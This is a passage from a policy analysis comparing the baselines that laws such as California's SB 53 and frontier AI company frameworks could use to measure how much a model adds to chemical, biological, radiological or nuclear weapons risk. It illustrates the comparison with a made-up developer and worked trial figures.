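The type of weapon matters too. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) compared attack plans that non-experts wrote using an unreleased model with plans they wrote using a search engine. They confirmed that the model materially improved plans only for radiological weapons, not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. The participants built nothing, so the result does not show what would happen in a laboratory. But where a closed model adds little to a search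 engine, an attacker whom the model refuses can use a search engine and does not need Delta.

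## Which baseline a law or a company should use

How much a closed model adds depends on the attacker and the task, but a law or a company's framework needs a baseline that works for every model it covers. Six main candidates appear in existing laws, company frameworks and research.

Suppose Arden builds a new closed model that is exactly as capable as Delta. In the made-up trial, 14 of 100 beginners succeed with either model, and five succeed with a library and a search engine. On a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, the new model scores 60 percent and the average human expert scores 30 percent. Arden's framework requires strong safeguards if a model enables at least eight more successes per 100 than the baseline. If the baseline is human experts, the framework requires strong safeguards when the model outscores them on the written test.

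| Baseline | Baseline result | New model's result | Strong safeguards? | How the baseline moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 5 successes | 14 successes | Yes | Slowly |
| Public sources other than foundation models | Similar text for 120 of 200 answers | 80 answers without a public equivalent | Arden must first assess the 80 | Grows as people publish |
| Tools of 2021 | 5 successes | 14 successes | Yes | Does not move |
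| Tools of 2023 | 7 successes | 14 successes | No | Does not move |
| Human experts | 30 percent | 60 percent | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Best released model | 14 successes | 14 successes | No | Rises with better releases |
| Competitor's closed model, without its safeguards | 20 successes | 14 successes | No | Rises or falls |
| Competitor's closed model, with its safeguards | 5.75 successes | 14 successes | Yes | Rises or falls |

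### Baselines without AI models

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) divide baselines into two groups. "Pre-AI" baselines leave out modern AI, while "post-AI" baselines include the most dangerous models already available.

The simplest pre-AI baseline is a group of people without access to AI, such as the internet-only group in the eight-week laboratory trial. It lets researchers measure the whole effect of having a model, and no company can change the result by releasing another one. But such a group is becoming harder to set up, because search engines now show AI-written answers and link to many AI-written pages. Researchers have to block this material or give participants a fixed collection of documents.

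California, New York and Illinois instead use public sources other than foundation models as the baseline. A developer can apply this baseline by searching those sources for each answer, without running a trial. In the example, Arden finds similar text for 120 of the new model's 200 answers and can set those aside. It still has to assess the other 80, which are mostly advice about particular failed experiments.

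The search shows whether information exists, but not whether a beginner would have found it or known how to use it. It also cannot show how dangerous the remaining 80 answers are. Arden therefore needs a second baseline to assess them, and SB 53 does not specify one.

### The tools of a past year

A company that fixes its baseline in a past year can compare models released years apart on the same scale. OpenAI uses 2021 for one of its weapons tiers, and Anthropic has used 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two, at the end of 2022. In the made-up trial, two more beginners succeed with 2023 chatbots than with 2021 tools, so Arden's new model adds nine successes over the 2021 baseline but only seven over the 2023 one. Arden could stay below its own threshold by choosing the later year. Alaga and Chen give 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline, so the boundary between their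 two groups is also unclear.

Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns that a fixed baseline year could put a company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Companies may also be unable to keep to that baseline without industry-wide or international standards.

Comparing with a fixed year also counts changes unrelated to AI as part of the model's effect. Suppose cheaper laboratory kits raise the number of beginners who succeed without AI from five to nine, and the number who succeed with the new model from 14 to 18. Against the 2021 result of five, the model appears to add 13 successes, but four of them come from the kits. A developer also can't give a control group the internet of 2021, so it has to estimate the 2021 result or reuse one from an earlier study.

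The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biological thresholds leaves open whether to tie the baseline to a fixed year, because a fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting but may be too inflexible to last.

### Human experts

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "expert-level assistance", and developers often compare models with experts on written tests. These tests are much cheaper than laboratory trials, and the experts' score does not change when somebody releases a model. But a high score does not show how much a model helps a beginner. The comparison with experts also cannot distinguish dangerous models from one another once they all outscore the experts, as Beam and 12 rival models did on questions about pathogens.

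The result also depends on which experts take the test and how the developer combines their answers. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that meaningful comparisons between people and models require more rigorous and transparent human baselines, and they provide a checklist for reporting them. Suppose a panel of specialists pooling their answers would score 65 percent on Arden's test. The new model beats the average specialist by 30 points but would score five points below the panel. If Arden's framework mentions only "expert level", Arden can choose the comparison that suits it.

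### The best released model

Reflection and Microsoft both compare their models with open-weight ones. If attackers would otherwise use open-weight models, this is the best baseline for measuring how much one more closed model would help them. Anyone with suitable hardware can also check the comparison.

Arden's new model provides no more help than Delta, so under this baseline it needs no strong safeguards. Yet a beginner with either model is almost three times as likely to succeed as one with only a library and a search engine.

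Another weakness is that a careless developer can set the baseline for everyone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model it has hardly evaluated, even if another company would consider that model too dangerous to release. They want decisions about open release to depend on demonstrated safety instead of precedent. Nobody can recall published weights, so this baseline can rise but not fall.

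### Competitors' closed models

A company that compares its models with competitors' closed ones, as Meta's framework allows, has to decide whether to count the competitor's safeguards.

Suppose Corvin's closed model would enable 20 successes per 100 without safeguards, six more than Arden's new model. Corvin's safeguards stop 95 percent of attackers, who then use a library and a search engine. The number who succeed is:

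0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75

Arden's model without safeguards enables 8.25 more successes than Corvin's model with safeguards, enough to cross the threshold. But if everyone Corvin refused switched to Delta, 14.3 would succeed, and Arden's model would again add nothing.

Arden would struggle to obtain these numbers. Williams and colleagues note that companies may keep some safeguards secret, and that outsiders may not be able to detect all of them from a model's behavior. It is difficult for a company to judge even its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

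A competitor's model is therefore a weak reason to relax safeguards, but it can be a good reason to add them. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an imaginary developer lists three models whose makers had adopted extra weapons safeguards as a precaution. The developer presumes that any model with similar scores on biology tests also needs such safeguards, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise. If the presumption is wrong, the developer has added unnecessary safeguards, which is a much smaller mistake than removing necessary ones.

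### Choosing a baseline for each decision

A company can use different baselines for different decisions. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between deciding whether a model could enable extreme harm without safeguards and deciding whether the company can release it with safeguards.

A fixed baseline suits the first decision, because a model does not become less capable when somebody publishes another one. The comparison with Delta is more useful for the second decision, because it can help Arden work out which safeguards would stop people who have an alternative, and whether money would do more good elsewhere, such as in screening DNA orders.

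For a law, the right baseline also depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Under SB 53, the company mainly has to assess the risk and disclose how it manages it. A baseline that exaggerates what a model adds creates some unnecessary work for the company, which is a smaller harm than the state failing to learn about a serious danger, as may happen if the baseline understates what the model adds. It is therefore reasonable for a disclosure law to leave released models out of the baseline.

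This baseline would be harder to justify as the only test in a law that could keep a model off the market. Before banning Arden's model, a regulator should also know whether the ban would prevent many attacks or whether the attackers would just switch to Delta.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Williams and colleagues think it permits the comparison with open models under its sixth commitment, on security. They find the fifth commitment, on safety measures, less clear.

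METR based its example framework mainly on the Code, but cautions that the example may not follow the Code in every respect. The framework's imaginary developer, Arden, has to protect a model's weights against theft unless the model is worse than an open-weight model already on the market. Arden's new model only equals the open-weight model Delta, so Arden would have to protect it until somebody released a better open-weight model.

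This exception makes sense if the open-weight model is better at everything, but METR's wording does not specify which capabilities count. If Arden's model were worse than a new open-weight model at coding but better at virology, a weapons maker would still have a reason to steal it.

METR's example has no similar exception for safety measures, such as filters on questions about weapons. This fits a strict reading of the Code, since drafters who wanted to allow the comparison for safety could have included it there too. But METR also notes that the Code does not prescribe particular risk tiers, so a developer might define its weapons tier as a large improvement over released models and benefit from the comparison without an exception. Companies have much the same freedom under SB 53.

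### Reporting against two baselines

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline and disclose more about the factors that affect risk. They also want developers to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

A developer could also report its results against both a fixed and a current baseline. Arden's new model adds nine successes to the tools of 2021 and none to the best released model. Suppose its next model adds 16 successes to the 2021 tools and one to the best released model, and the model after that adds 24 and one. The difference between the two figures is the best released model's gain over the 2021 tools, which grows from nine successes to 15 and then 23. If Arden reported only the current comparison, readers would see increases of zero, one and one.

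The figures are comparable only if the tasks and participants stay similar. Because Delta's weights are open, evaluators can keep an unchanged copy and test it alongside each new model to check whether the trial itself has become easier. A closed model is a poor reference because its developer can alter or withdraw it.

Reporting the risk before and after safeguards would also help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that companies in most mature safety-critical industries do this. Suppose Arden's safeguards stop 95 percent of attackers. If those attackers then use a library and a search engine, about 5.5 in 100 attackers succeed, compared with 14 in 100 without the safeguards. If they all switch to Delta instead, 14 in 100 succeed with or without the safeguards. Together, these figures would show that the safeguards work well on Arden's own model but don't reduce the risk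 from attackers who can switch to Delta.

Reporting results does not ensure that anyone acts on them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who could veto a decision.

### Limiting the total increase

Regulators could also cap the total danger from released models, for example at 21 successes per 100, or 1.5 times Delta's level.

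Developers might rush to use up this allowance before their competitors did. A developer could also ignore the cap and publish a model that enabled 30 successes. Regulators would then have to either raise the cap, which would reward the breach, or keep it and forbid models that seemed to add nothing to what people could already download. Keeping the cap might still prevent some harm, since a second model at the same level could be easier to run or could make up for the first one's mistakes.

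The number also needs a justification. Nobody chose Delta's level for its safety, so 1.5 times that level has no special significance. A limit on expected harm would be easier to defend. Anterola and colleagues propose separating the harm that would happen without AI from the harm AI adds, then checking which kinds of access keep the harm within an acceptable range.

Anterola and colleagues applied this method to cyberattacks. As of June 2026, they found that public access to the most advanced models exceeded the acceptable range, even with ordinary strong safeguards. Only keeping the models inside the company was clearly safe enough. Limiting access to trusted customers could also be enough, if independent auditors confirmed that identity checks, monitoring and other protections worked. These results depend on assumed figures, which they want to replace with estimates based on past attacks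 and with audited data on safeguards.

A similar calculation for biological weapons would be even more uncertain because there have been few attacks to learn from. But a limit on harm has an advantage over a limit on test scores, because it would let developers release more capable models if suppliers got better at stopping dangerous DNA orders.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a more modest approach. Developers would commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current level, and share enough information to make this possible. This could slow a decline in safeguards, but it would not stop capabilities from rising. Its effect would also depend on whose standards counted. If they included those of Delta's developer, the required protection against help with weapons could be close to zero.

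### When a developer should test again

Under the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, an open-weight developer should repeat the affected safety tests after any material change to the model's training data, post-training, architecture, ability to use tools or act as an agent, or method of release. If Delta's developer let the model search scientific databases, for example, the old tests would no longer be enough.

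Including the method of release is particularly useful because a model is harder to control once anyone can download it. Tse and colleagues describe how GLM-5.3 first went to vetted security partners, then became available more widely through an online service. Its developer published the weights only after completing the safety evaluations. Releasing a model in stages gives the developer several chances to stop before publishing the weights, which it cannot undo.

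But all five are changes by the developer, so none would require a new test when another company released a better model or a biology company retrained Delta. The framework's periodic reviews of the cumulative trend could catch changes made by others, but they would be more reliable if a specific event triggered them, such as the release of a model that enables five more successes per 100 than the best released model at the last review.

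Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models. Open-weight models that exceed them should undergo the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Models that match them need standardized tests, and models well below them need less. This saves effort, but the thresholds rise as closed models improve. In two years, a new model as capable as Delta might need only light testing, although it could help a weapons maker just as much as Delta does now. Developers could prevent this by fully testing every model above a fixed level of danger, however capable closed models become.

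### What SB 53's annual review can change

SB 53 requires an annual review, but the review does not have to consider any of these remedies. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* limits the department's recommendations to the three definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers. Those three do not include the public-information exclusion or the definition of a foundation model.

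The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of stakeholders, including the open-source community. It must also consider how simple the definitions are to apply, whether developers can tell in advance that the act will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. It accepted public comments until June 1, 2026.

The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The state's register of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as of August 2026, and none is known to have appeared by early December. The Government Operations Agency's recommendations, which the Governor of California announced on November 18, are a separate document. Their "baseline standards" are minimum requirements for AI companies, not a point of comparison for measuring risk. But if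 the state sets a minimum standard for weapons risk, it may also have to choose the point of comparison, which SB 53 leaves to companies.

The annual review could still help the state learn more about released models. If legislators lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the act might cover Beam, whose training took roughly 5 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25 operations, depending on the estimate. However, a developer with no more than $500 million in annual revenue would still have to produce only the short transparency report, which need not assess weapons risk. To make such a developer report what its model adds, legislators would also have to lower the revenue limit.

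The department can only recommend these changes, and the legislature would have to enact them. Legislators could also act before the department reports, by amending the exclusion or requiring companies to report against both a fixed and a current baseline.
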